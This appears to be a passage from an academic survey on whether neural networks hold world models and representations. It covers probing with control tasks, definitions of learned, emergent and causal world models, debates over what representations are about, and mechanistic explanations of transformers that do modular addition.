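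We could rule out the spring by requiring that the exosystem have no causal effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani responds that anyone who cites the theorem to show that brains need models would then have to check that brains meet this stricter requirement. He also builds on Chalmers's clock to give a counterexample that meets it. In this example, waves alternate between high and low, and a rock contains a natural clock, such as a reliable pattern of radiation. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. The rock stays where it lands, and no later wave affects it.

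Now sort the rock's states into two groups:

| Group | Rock on the beach | Rock on the seabed | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Even times | Odd times | High |
| B | Odd times | Even times | Low |

The groups alternate exactly as the waves do, so the rock satisfies both criteria without further contact with the sea. Yet it is hard to believe that the rock contains a model of the waves. We created the match by choosing the groups, and the rock does not use it. Chalmers's requirement that the parts match does little to exclude the rock, because the waves have only one variable with two values.

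Thobani adds that a person could not use the rock as a model either, because the clock never repeats a state and specifying which states belong in each group would take an infinitely long list. This seems too strong for his own example. A person who could read the time from the rock's radiation would only have to check whether the time was odd or even. The argument is more convincing for targets that follow a complicated rule, where the states in a group might share nothing but their matching target state.

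Thobani's initial suggestion is that the criteria leave out how a model is used. On his account, some variables in a genuine model make predictions that represent variables in the target, and an agent, which may be a person or a controller, can use these predictions to succeed at a task. Whether something is a model therefore depends partly on who or what uses it. He thinks a model may also need some ability to run without input from its target, but not complete independence. His account does not explain what makes a prediction represent one variable and not another.

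### Repairing the theorems

One way to defend the internal model principle is to state more carefully what it shows. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) spell out its assumptions and find two of them strong. The first, error feedback, requires the controller to stop reacting to the system while the system is on target. Many ordinary controllers don't meet this requirement. For example, a controller that must keep a noisy system within a margin around its target has to react to the noise even when the system is inside the margin. The second assumption, which they find hard to motivate, is that once the system has settled, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system. Without it, they can still prove that the controller has a model, but it is a model of the whole system, including the controller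 itself. They also emphasise that a model in this sense is a mapping in an outside designer's description of the systems, not a mechanism inside the controller. Thobani's complaint is largely that people have treated such a mapping as evidence of such a mechanism.

Wentworth tries to recover the stronger conclusion by adding an information bottleneck, which limits what a regulator can pass on from its inputs to its later choices. He argues that this bottleneck can force an optimal minimal regulator to construct a model internally. This answers the putter better than redefining "model" would, because it identifies circumstances in which a simple response to each input is no longer enough. By adding the condition, however, he gives up the claim that every good regulator needs a model.

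*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) measures regulation by the algorithmic complexity of the world's output, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A simple output under regulation narrows down the simplest worlds that could have produced it. But the paper acknowledges that a simple output does not, in general, guarantee that the world and the regulator share information, so it turns to a probabilistic version.

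In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a weaker version of the original theorem, in which every good regulator can be *interpreted* as having a model. An observer first decides which joint states of the agent and its environment count as good. The agent is a good regulator if these good states include a non-empty set that the system never leaves once inside it. For each state of the agent, the observer then lists the environment states that occur with it in that set, and treats them as the states the agent believes possible. Virgo and colleagues prove that these attributed beliefs always change consistently with how the environment works, although the agent may forget some of what it could have inferred.

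A device on the row of five cells shows how little this requires. The device has no sensors and repeatedly pushes the marker right, then left. It succeeds as long as the marker never reaches either end. If the marker starts in cell 2, it moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3. An observer can say that the device believes the marker is in cell 2 before each push to the right, and in cell 3 before each push to the left. But the device would also have succeeded if the marker had started in cell 1. An observer who includes this case will say that the device believes the marker is in cell 1 or 2 before each push to the right, and in cell 2 or 3 before each push to the left. The theorem allows both interpretations.

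Virgo and colleagues apply their theorem even to a doorstop, which has only one state. Under the theorem, the doorstop can be interpreted as having an unchanging belief that the door is in one of the states in which the doorstop does its job. They call this model trivial and do not recommend taking it seriously. A detective is at the other extreme, since her beliefs change in complicated ways as she finds clues and questions witnesses. Many systems fall between the two, and Virgo and colleagues do not yet offer a measure of how trivial a model is. They say that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system, but that the observer chooses the interpretation. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they do not conclude that designing a good regulator must begin with building a model.

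## Representing: information, use and error

Virgo and colleagues let an observer choose what the states of a device stand for. An investigator who probes a network makes a similar choice, but she then checks it on inputs that played no part in making it. Suppose she wants to know whether a network trained on the row of five cells represents the marker's position. She works in four steps:

1. She runs the network on many sequences of moves and records the activations at one layer after the last move. Each run gives her a list of numbers, h.
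2. She labels each list with the cell in which the marker ended up.
3. Using most of the runs, she fits a linear map from activations to cells. It predicts the cell as w · h + b, where the weights w and the constant b take whatever values make the squared errors smallest.
4. She tests the map on the remaining runs.

For a property that comes in categories, such as a word's part of speech, the probe computes a score for each category and turns the scores into probabilities.

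If the probe succeeds in step 4, the activations carry information about the position, but we may still have learned little about the network. A powerful probe could itself have computed the cell. The moves may already have contained enough information to determine the position before the network processed them. The network may also never use the information that the probe finds.

### What a probe can learn by itself

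In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. They then built a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels. A word kept its label wherever it appeared, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

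| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The small network was hardly more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels, and it learned the nonsense labels almost as well. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. In a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, it did better on the control (93.0%) than on the real labels (92.3%). Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on parts of speech to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

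Taking selectivity into account can also change which layer seems to represent a property. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

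That suggestion creates a difficulty for control tasks, because if the activations identify the word, they help predict any labels that depend only on the word, including random ones. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on random labels, although the paper's other tests had pointed to high selectivity. It concludes that control accuracy may not measure the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure reflects both the final accuracy and the effort of learning the labels.

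A control also has to allow the probe the same shortcuts as the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a state from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state came. The control therefore shuffled labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

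### A definition with a diagram

Li and colleagues turn probing into a definition of a world model. Their diagram has two routes from the world to the model:

```
X ---f1---> Z ---f2---> Y
^           |
α           g
|           v
W ---φ1---> M
```

In our example, the world W is the marker on its row. An observation function α turns what happens there into the network's input X, the list of moves. The first part of the network, f1, turns the input into activations Z, and the rest, f2, turns the activations into the output Y. The probe g leads from the activations to M, the space of values that the model can take, here the cell numbers. Finally, φ1 leads straight from the world to M by naming the marker's cell. The activations contain a world model if both routes give the same result:

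φ1 = g ∘ f1 ∘ α

The symbol ∘ means applying the functions from right to left. Mathematicians say such a diagram commutes. Li and colleagues expect the equation to hold only approximately in real networks.

Without restrictions on g and φ1, every network would meet the definition. We could pick any g and define φ1 as whatever the upper route produces, much as Thobani grouped the rock's states to match the waves. And if g were very complicated, its success would mainly show that the network had not destroyed the information in its input. Both functions must therefore come from classes of simple functions that the investigator fixes in advance. She might restrict g to linear maps or to the values of single units, and let φ1 be any function that a person can describe, though Li and colleagues admit that the second class is vague.

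Even a simple g can succeed for uninteresting reasons. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *learned* only if no comparably simple function extracts the same values directly from the input X. On the row, a model of the position fails this test if the marker never pushes against an end. The position then equals the count, so if we write each move as a number x, which is 1 for R and −1 for L,

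position = 2 + x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

The position is a linear function of the moves, so a linear probe could decode it perfectly from an untrained network that only copied its input into its activations.

A control task would not expose the problem. If we assigned each run a random cell, the probe would fail on new runs, so its selectivity would be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that activations encode a property. Here the activations would encode the cell, but only because the moves already encode it.

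Runs that push against the ends make a better test, provided they are long enough. Consider the formula

2 + 0.8 (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + x₄

If we round the linear formula's result to the nearest cell, it is right on all sixteen runs of four moves. After R, R, R, L, for example, it gives 3.4, which rounds to 3. No linear formula with rounding is right on every run of five moves. The investigator should therefore use longer runs, fit the same kind of probe to the raw moves and to the activations, and see how much better it does with the activations.

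A world model is *emergent* if no simple function extracts it from the output Y. If the network's task is to report the marker's cell and it does so correctly, its output already contains the position, so it is no surprise that its activations do too. A task that requires only the legal next moves is more revealing, because the correct output is the same for cells 1, 2 and 3, which all allow both moves.

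The third term, *causal*, concerns how the rest of the network uses the model. A model is causally complete if it determines the whole output, so that some function φ2 from M to Y satisfies φ2 ∘ g = f2. Li and colleagues think this is too much to expect of a system like ChatGPT, so they also allow a model to determine only one aspect of the output. If h picks out this aspect, the condition becomes φ2 ∘ g = h ∘ f2, and the aspect must vary from input to input.

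These equations can hold by coincidence on ordinary inputs. Suppose a network holds two copies of the marker's position and uses only one. A probe of the unused copy would predict every report correctly. To tell the copies apart, we have to change one without the other, which creates activations that no sequence of moves would produce. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing the equations on such activations too.

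### The sentiment neuron

Li and colleagues illustrate their definition with a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with 4,096 units on about 82 million Amazon reviews and tested it on film reviews from IMDB. Applying a threshold to that unit's value classified 92.30% of the film reviews correctly as positive or negative. A linear classifier that used all 4,096 units classified 92.88% correctly, so the other units added very little. In the diagram, W contains the reviewers and their feelings, φ1 is the judgement of a human labeller, and g extracts the unit's value.

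Whether this model is learned depends on how we describe the input. The network received a string of characters, and it is hard to see how a linear function of characters could recover a reviewer's mood. But an older linear classifier that weighted words and short phrases had already reached 91.87% on the same reviews. If we count words as the input, the network did only slightly better than a method that does little more than add up favourable and unfavourable phrases. The older method did need labelled reviews to set all its weights, whereas the unit developed as the network learned to predict characters.

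The model is more plausibly emergent, since the next character of a review usually does not indicate the reviewer's mood. There is also evidence that it is causal. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at 1 during text generation, the network wrote praise. When they fixed it at −1, the network wrote mostly complaints, although some of these contained favourable sentences. Li and colleagues count the model as causal but not complete, because the unit affects the sentiment of the text but does not determine each character.

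Donnelly and Roegiest later questioned the unit's role in prediction, and the experiment does not rule out their doubts. Holding a unit at an extreme value can show that it can steer the text, but not how much the network depends on it when processing an ordinary review.

### Maps of places and dates

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported a more ambitious result in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They gave place names to Meta's Llama-2 language models and recorded the activations at the end of each name. Linear probes could then use these activations to predict the rough latitude and longitude of places outside the probes' training data. Other probes predicted when historical figures had lived. Gurnee and Tegmark took these results as evidence that language models learn more coherent representations of the real world, not only superficial statistics.

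Li and colleagues reply that more work would be needed to show that these maps are learned in their sense, because statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough map. Texts about neighbouring places mention similar languages, weather and institutions. Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from such statistics in 2009.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the objection on Gurnee and Tegmark's data by replacing the activations with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. With these embeddings, R², the share of the variation in the target that a probe's predictions account for, was 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of places and 0.42 to 0.57 for people's years of death.

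The language models did considerably better, with values as high as 0.91. But where Barenholtz could examine their advantage, it came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, probes of both language models and embeddings ordered items poorly. Much of the remaining advantage came from identifying which place or person a name referred to. Static embeddings with a separate entry for each Wikipedia article matched one of the smaller Llama-2 models on years of death.

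Barenholtz also found that static embeddings could distinguish twelve emotions in stories that never named the emotion. Leaving out the emotion's name therefore does not rule out an explanation based on word associations. The comparison concerns only what a probe can decode, however, and has no bearing on experiments that alter the activations.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why such maps appear. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j occur near each other. Word embeddings approximately encode the table

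Mᵢⱼ ≈ log (Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

which records how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Suppose that for the months of the year, this number depends only on how far apart the two months are. Karkada and colleagues prove that the embedding must then consist of waves. If x is a month's place in the year, running from −1 to 1, the two slowest waves are proportional to cos(πx) and sin(πx), which arrange the months in a circle. Historical years produce waves too, although they do not repeat, and a linear probe can recover the year by adding several of the waves together. The more waves it uses, the finer its estimate.

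The predictions matched both word embeddings and large language models. The circle of months remained in embeddings of moderate size even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the season.

This result makes the objection from co-occurrence more precise but less damaging. A network can acquire a map by doing little more than summarising its text, so a successful linear probe is not evidence of sophisticated processing. But the text has this structure because people write about a world with seasons and countries, so the map in the activations carries information about that world. We cannot determine from the probe whether the map represents places or the way people use place names.

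### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science and proposes a way to measure each. She regards them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

The first is *information*. The activations h must carry information about a property Z, which we can measure as

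I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the entropy of the property and H(Z | h) is the entropy that remains once we know the activations. A probe can put a lower limit on the information because its average cross-entropy loss, which penalises it for giving the right label a low probability, is at least H(Z | h). If the marker is equally likely to be in any of the five cells, H(Z) is about 2.32 bits, so an average loss of 0.3 bits would mean that the activations carry at least 2.02 bits of information about the marker's position. Harding counts the criterion as met if we can find a probe whose loss on new inputs is below a chosen threshold.

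The second criterion, *use*, requires the network to use the information to perform its task. To test this, we reduce the information in the activations and check whether the output gets worse. We do not know how the later layers read the activations, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. Her *ablate* intervention must make every successful and plausible probe less certain about Z, while the predictions of probes for other properties stay roughly the same. In a later version of the paper, she suggests that plausible probes should be linear and no larger than their accuracy requires.

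The third is *misrepresentation*, which requires that the activations can be wrong about the property Z. A *correct* intervention shifts the probes' predictions towards the true label, again without disturbing other properties. If the output improves, the activations had misrepresented Z. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from Google, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. If she is right, changing them to mark the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

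The criteria give sensible results for the row of cells. Suppose again that a network reports the trimmed count and also holds the true position without using it. The position meets only the information criterion. The count also meets the use criterion, because it usually matches the cell and the report depends on it. After R, R, R, L, changing the count from 4 to 3 makes the report correct, so the count had misrepresented the cell.

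But on runs that avoid the ends, we cannot change the information about the cell without changing the information about the count, because the two are always equal. Harding accepts that in such cases there may be no fact about which property the activations represent. She also acknowledges that no one can check every other property, so investigators must choose which ones to hold steady, and the evidence comes in degrees.

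A better output is also an imperfect sign that an error has been corrected. If a later layer mistakenly subtracted 1 from the count, the report after R, R, R, L would be right by accident, and correcting the count would make the report wrong. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, goes further and argues that representation need not lead to success at all. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but he still has a map. Yetman therefore requires only that the information make possible some robust behaviour related to the property, and that the structure help cause that behaviour. This account handles the misused map better than Harding's tests, but it makes errors harder to identify, because failure no longer counts against the map or the way its owner uses it.

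### What the structure is about

Harding's tests require a task, because only a task makes one output better than another. Whether the count is wrong after R, R, R, L depends on whether the task is to name cells or to count moves. Harding stipulates the task and does not say what would determine it if she did not. Philosophers have proposed three main kinds of account of what fixes a representation's content.

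On informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) defends the view that language models represent the world, and cites probing results as evidence that their activations carry the necessary information. But a state carries information about many things, and information alone doesn't explain how a state could be wrong. A count of 4 usually occurs when the marker is in cell 4, and sometimes when it is in cell 3 after a wasted push. If the count represented exactly the conditions in which it occurs, it would represent "cell 4, or cell 3 after a wasted push" and could never be wrong.

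Structural theories start from a match between relations inside the system and relations outside it. Such matches are too common to fix content by themselves, so most defenders add that the system must exploit the match. For example, rats have brain cells that respond to particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. Several models of rats' route planning suggest that their brains use these relations between cells to find the shortest path. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, says exploitation requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the internal relations and that its success depend on how well they match the target. A chance match between distances in a frog's neural activity and distances among faraway asteroids would fail the second requirement, because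 the asteroids make no difference to how well the frog does.

Like Harding's tests, the second requirement assumes a standard of success. Teleosemantic theories take this standard from a system's history. Frogs developed the habit of snapping at small black flying things because such things were usually nutritious. The behaviour therefore succeeds when a frog catches food, and a frog that catches a pellet has made a mistake. For an artificial network, the obvious history is its training. If designers trained the network on the row by correcting it whenever it named the wrong cell, and some runs pushed against the ends, training favoured the cell over the count. If no run did, training rewarded both equally. Appealing instead to the designers' intention that the outputs name cells would make the standard depend on a user again, which these theories are supposed to avoid.

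### Can text alone be enough?

Most language models have learned largely from text, so it is doubtful that their internal structures could represent anything else. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this doubt in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers one of the islanders in place of the other. Bender and Koller argue that it could send sensible messages about coconuts without being able to connect the word "coconut" to actual coconuts.

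*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that people, too, often have contact with things they talk about only through other people's words. Williams thinks it is hard to build an informational theory on such indirect contact, because people constantly write about things that are absent, past or fictional. He turns to structure and training instead.

Williams argues that different stages of training give a model different tasks. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and is rewarded for matching the text whether or not the text is true. Many models then go through fine-tuning, in which people rate answers for qualities such as honesty and the model learns to produce answers they would prefer. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków but few people had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail by the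 standard of giving true answers but succeed by the standard of pre-training, because "Warsaw" would remain the most likely next word.

A model with only pre-training might still represent the world, because it might use an accurate internal map as a step towards predicting what people will write. Williams proposes testing this with facts that differ from the most common associations. For example, Australia's capital is Canberra, but people probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often. An experimenter could adjust the model's activations to match either the real capitals or the common associations more closely. The change that improves performance more would show which match the model exploits.

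Chen and colleagues came close to this experiment in 2023. They probed two language models for the coordinates of cities and then altered the activations. When they pushed the activations away from a city's true coordinates, the models became much worse at naming its country. Pushing them closer helped only slightly. This is evidence that the models used the spatial information. But Williams notes that both models had only been pre-trained, so Chen and colleagues should have measured success by the likelihood of the answers, not by their truth. They also did not test whether changing how well the activations matched word statistics would have had a larger effect.

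*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) uses teleosemantics to argue that the features of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, because of the history that selected them. On this view, fine-tuning then redirects representation towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings, and neither stage makes a model represent the world itself. The paper adds that a system may not need to represent the world in order to understand.

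Williams holds that fine-tuning selects against false answers because they are false. But if every rater believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, they would reward "Sydney" even though that answer is false. The frog's case is different, because a pellet fails to nourish it whatever anyone believes. Williams could reply that facts usually help cause raters' beliefs, and so influence training indirectly. But facts influence what people write in the same way. If such indirect influence is enough, pre-training should also select for truth, which he denies.

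He could better reply that the two processes have different aims, since raters try to reject falsehoods while pre-training teaches the model to imitate true and false sentences alike. But raters can be wrong, and whether their aim is still enough to make a model's structures about the world depends on how much weight a theory gives to human intentions. There would be less doubt about a language model that controls a robot, such as one Williams mentions that can fetch a sponge when someone spills a drink. If the model were rewarded in training only when the sponge reached the spill, it could not earn the reward just by matching a false belief that every rater shared.

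## Explaining: what the structure accounts for

We can explain why a network wrongly reports cell 4 by saying that it counts moves. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a statement an explanation, so they set different standards for when an internal structure explains what a network does.

### Four accounts of explanation

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave the classic account in 1948. On their *deductive-nomological* account, we explain an event by deducing it from true premises that include at least one law of nature. For example, light travels in straight lines, so we can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the sun's elevation:

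shadow = height / tan(elevation)

But the deduction also works in reverse. If the sun is at 45 degrees and the shadow is 10 metres long, the pole must be 10 metres high, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that high. Similarly, if a network holds a copy of the marker's position that it never uses, an investigator could treat the match between this copy and the network's reports as a law and deduce every report from it, even though the copy doesn't explain the reports.

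Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher proposed in the 1970s and 1980s that we explain phenomena by *unifying* them, deriving many from a few patterns of argument, as Newton did with falling bodies and orbiting planets. Kitcher's answer to the flagpole problem is that we already explain the heights of poles by how people made them, so deriving heights from shadows would add a pattern we don't need. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also link understanding to compression, but note that a zip file compresses data without helping anyone understand it. The count unifies well, because one rule covers both the network's correct reports and its mistakes. But if a network is always right, the most compact summary of its outputs is that it reports the marker's cell, and that summary doesn't mention internal structure.

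A *mechanistic* explanation describes a system's parts, what each part does and how they work together. To explain the mistaken 4 this way, we would have to show how the early layers compute the count and how the later layers turn it into a report. Saying only that the network counts would be a sketch of an explanation.

James Woodward holds that to explain something is to show what would have happened if things had been different. Cutting the flagpole in half would halve its shadow, but shining a lamp on the shadow would not shorten the pole. On this view, a structure explains a report if changing the structure's value would have changed the report in a definite way. Both this account and a mechanistic one exclude the unused copy, because it plays no part in producing the report.

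### Does the match explain the success?

A part can help explain a system's behaviour without representing anything. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey uses a gun's firing pin as an example. The pin reliably moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement makes the gun fire, but we gain nothing by saying it represents the trigger. Ramsey demands that anyone who posits a representation show that it does a job only a representation could do. He thinks many supposed representations fail this test because they merely respond to something and pass the effect on. Maps and simulations can pass because they are useful only if they resemble their targets.

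Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski (2017) and Nicholas Shea (2018) have tried to specify when a resemblance does such work. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require the similarity between structure and target to be causally relevant to the system's success. Shea requires the system to exploit a correspondence in performing its task, and he allows the correspondence to be a correlation instead of a structural similarity. None of these philosophers puts the argument in exactly this form, but we can reconstruct it as follows:

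1. A structure is a representation only if calling it one explains something that a description of its causes and effects leaves unexplained.
2. What such a description leaves unexplained is why the system succeeds at its task.
3. Calling the structure a representation explains this success only if the success depends on the match between the structure and its target.
4. Therefore, a structure is a representation only if its match with its target helps explain the system's success.

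A critic of the first premise could object that it confuses what exists with what is useful to mention. A photograph in a locked drawer is still a photograph of someone, even if it explains nothing. But people made the photograph to depict someone, and no one made the structures in a network for that purpose. If neither a user's intentions nor a role in the network's behaviour connects a structure to its target, it is hard to see what would.

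The second premise is more doubtful. A complete physical description of the network and the row would entail every correct report, so on the deductive-nomological account it would leave nothing out. Defenders have to appeal to unification and say that such a description treats each success separately and misses what the successes have in common. The premise also omits failures. The upside-down map of Toronto, for example, helps explain why its owner gets lost. We should therefore amend both the premise and the conclusion to include systematic failures as well as successes.

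Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use Woodward's idea to support the third premise. If the match matters, then making it worse should make the system less successful. It is better to test this by changing the target than by damaging the structure, since damage can also stop a part that represents nothing, such as a gun's firing pin. Suppose a network tracks positions in a row of five cells. If someone adds a sixth cell, the network will start to make mistakes at the new end, although nothing inside it has changed. Its earlier success must therefore have depended on how its structure related to the row.

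But a key also stops working when someone replaces the lock. Its success depended on its shape matching the old lock, yet a key doesn't represent a lock. Dependence on a match is therefore only a necessary condition for representation. In other work, Gładziejewski also requires that the system can use the structure when the target is absent and can detect its errors, which rules out the key. Alex Morgan raised a related problem in 2014. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room warms, so the order of its shapes matches the order of the temperatures, and the thermostat works only because of this match. If Morgan is right, dependence on a match does not separate maps from mere detectors as clearly as Ramsey hoped.

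### A network that adds

One of the most complete explanations of a network so far is of a small transformer that does modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap around after reaching a limit, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, with 0 following 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get the other pairs right too, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

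The researchers then worked out how the trained network adds:

1. It places each number on several circles. At frequency k, it turns the number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113.
2. Its attention layer and its neurons combine the positions of a and b into the position of their sum, using two identities from trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

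3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up these values over all its frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

One circle would not be reliable, because the right answer would score 1 and the numbers next to it on the circle would score 0.998. The network mainly uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on others. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

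Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the activations rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. They then examined the weights that turn the neurons' activations into scores for the possible answers. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, accounted for almost all of these weights. Along each direction, the predicted function of a + b explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the neurons' activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with one frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

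Finally, they altered the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its scores made it noticeably worse, while removing all the other frequencies reduced its loss, a measure of error, by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, and removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

The sum-of-cosines formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with the formula's values lowers the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula adds slightly better than the network does. It accounts for the network's right answers but leaves out some of its noise.

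The explanation meets all four standards fairly well. We can deduce the answers from it, and it replaces a table of thousands of sums with a few waves. Nanda and colleagues also located the steps in particular layers and showed what happens when some parts are missing. The explanation accounts for the grokking too. They tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the network built its method gradually, well before its accuracy on new pairs jumped. The jump came as the network discarded what it had memorised.

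The circles also pass the test from the argument about success. They match the task because 113 steps of 1 return to the starting point both on the circles and in the task. If the explanation is right, swapping the places of 3 and 7 on every circle would make the network treat 3 as 7 and 7 as 3, and so give wrong answers to nearly every sum that includes just one of them.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that other networks add differently. They found the method above, which they call the Clock, in a standard transformer that adds numbers from 0 to 58. When they trained a similar network in which attention gave every input the same weight, it used a different method, which they call the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, which is easier when attention can weight inputs differently.

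The Pizza also starts by placing the numbers on circles, but then takes the midpoint between a and b. On a clock face, the pairs 2 and 6, 3 and 5, and 4 and 4 all add up to 8, and their midpoints all lie on the line that runs from 4 through the centre to 10. The network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The two methods therefore give different scores:

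Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza's score shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. In the network without ordinary attention, the score of the right answer depended strongly on a − b, as the Pizza predicts. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have seemed a good fit.

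This network also had three other circles that hardly affected its answers. On their own they gave 16.7% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for the three main circles. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they are left over from an earlier stage of training. They are a real example of how an investigator can see a structure clearly in a network even though it explains little of the network's final behaviour.

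In other networks, some circles may work as Clocks and others as Pizzas. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis in detail. Perfect accuracy on the same task therefore does not show that another network uses the method Nanda and colleagues described, though these results don't refute their account of their own network.

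More recent work has made it easier to tell the two methods apart. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial scores from each formula and found that the Clock's waves explained 81% of the variation in the Pizza's scores, and vice versa. Since each formula's waves fit the other's scores so well, the team used more specific tests. In their own networks, which added numbers from 0 to 30, including the Pizza's waves alongside the Clock's raised the explained variation by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 points if the scores had come from a Pizza. The score of the right answer also depended very little on the difference between the two numbers.

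Their results also show that the share of behaviour explained depends on how we measure it. In networks they trained in a standard way, the Clock's waves explained only 57% of the variation in the scores, but a function built from those waves gave the right answer for every pair left out of training. Changing the training spread the same method over more of the 256 neurons, from the equivalent of about 154 equally important ones to 254. So an explanation can describe the method correctly without telling us which neurons carry it out in another network.

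Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different explanations depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for the task. That would unify the results, but we would still need the details of the Pizza to predict that it will perform poorly on pairs of numbers on opposite sides of its circle.

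### When several explanations fit

The Clock and the Pizza give different scores, so experiments can distinguish them. Some rivals are much harder to separate. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute this from simpler operations. For example:

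- (a or b) and not (a and b)
- (a and not b) or (b and not a)

The first computes whether both inputs are true, and the second computes which one is true alone. They give the same output for all four possible combinations of inputs, so we have to look inside them to tell them apart, rather than try new cases as we can with the count and the position.

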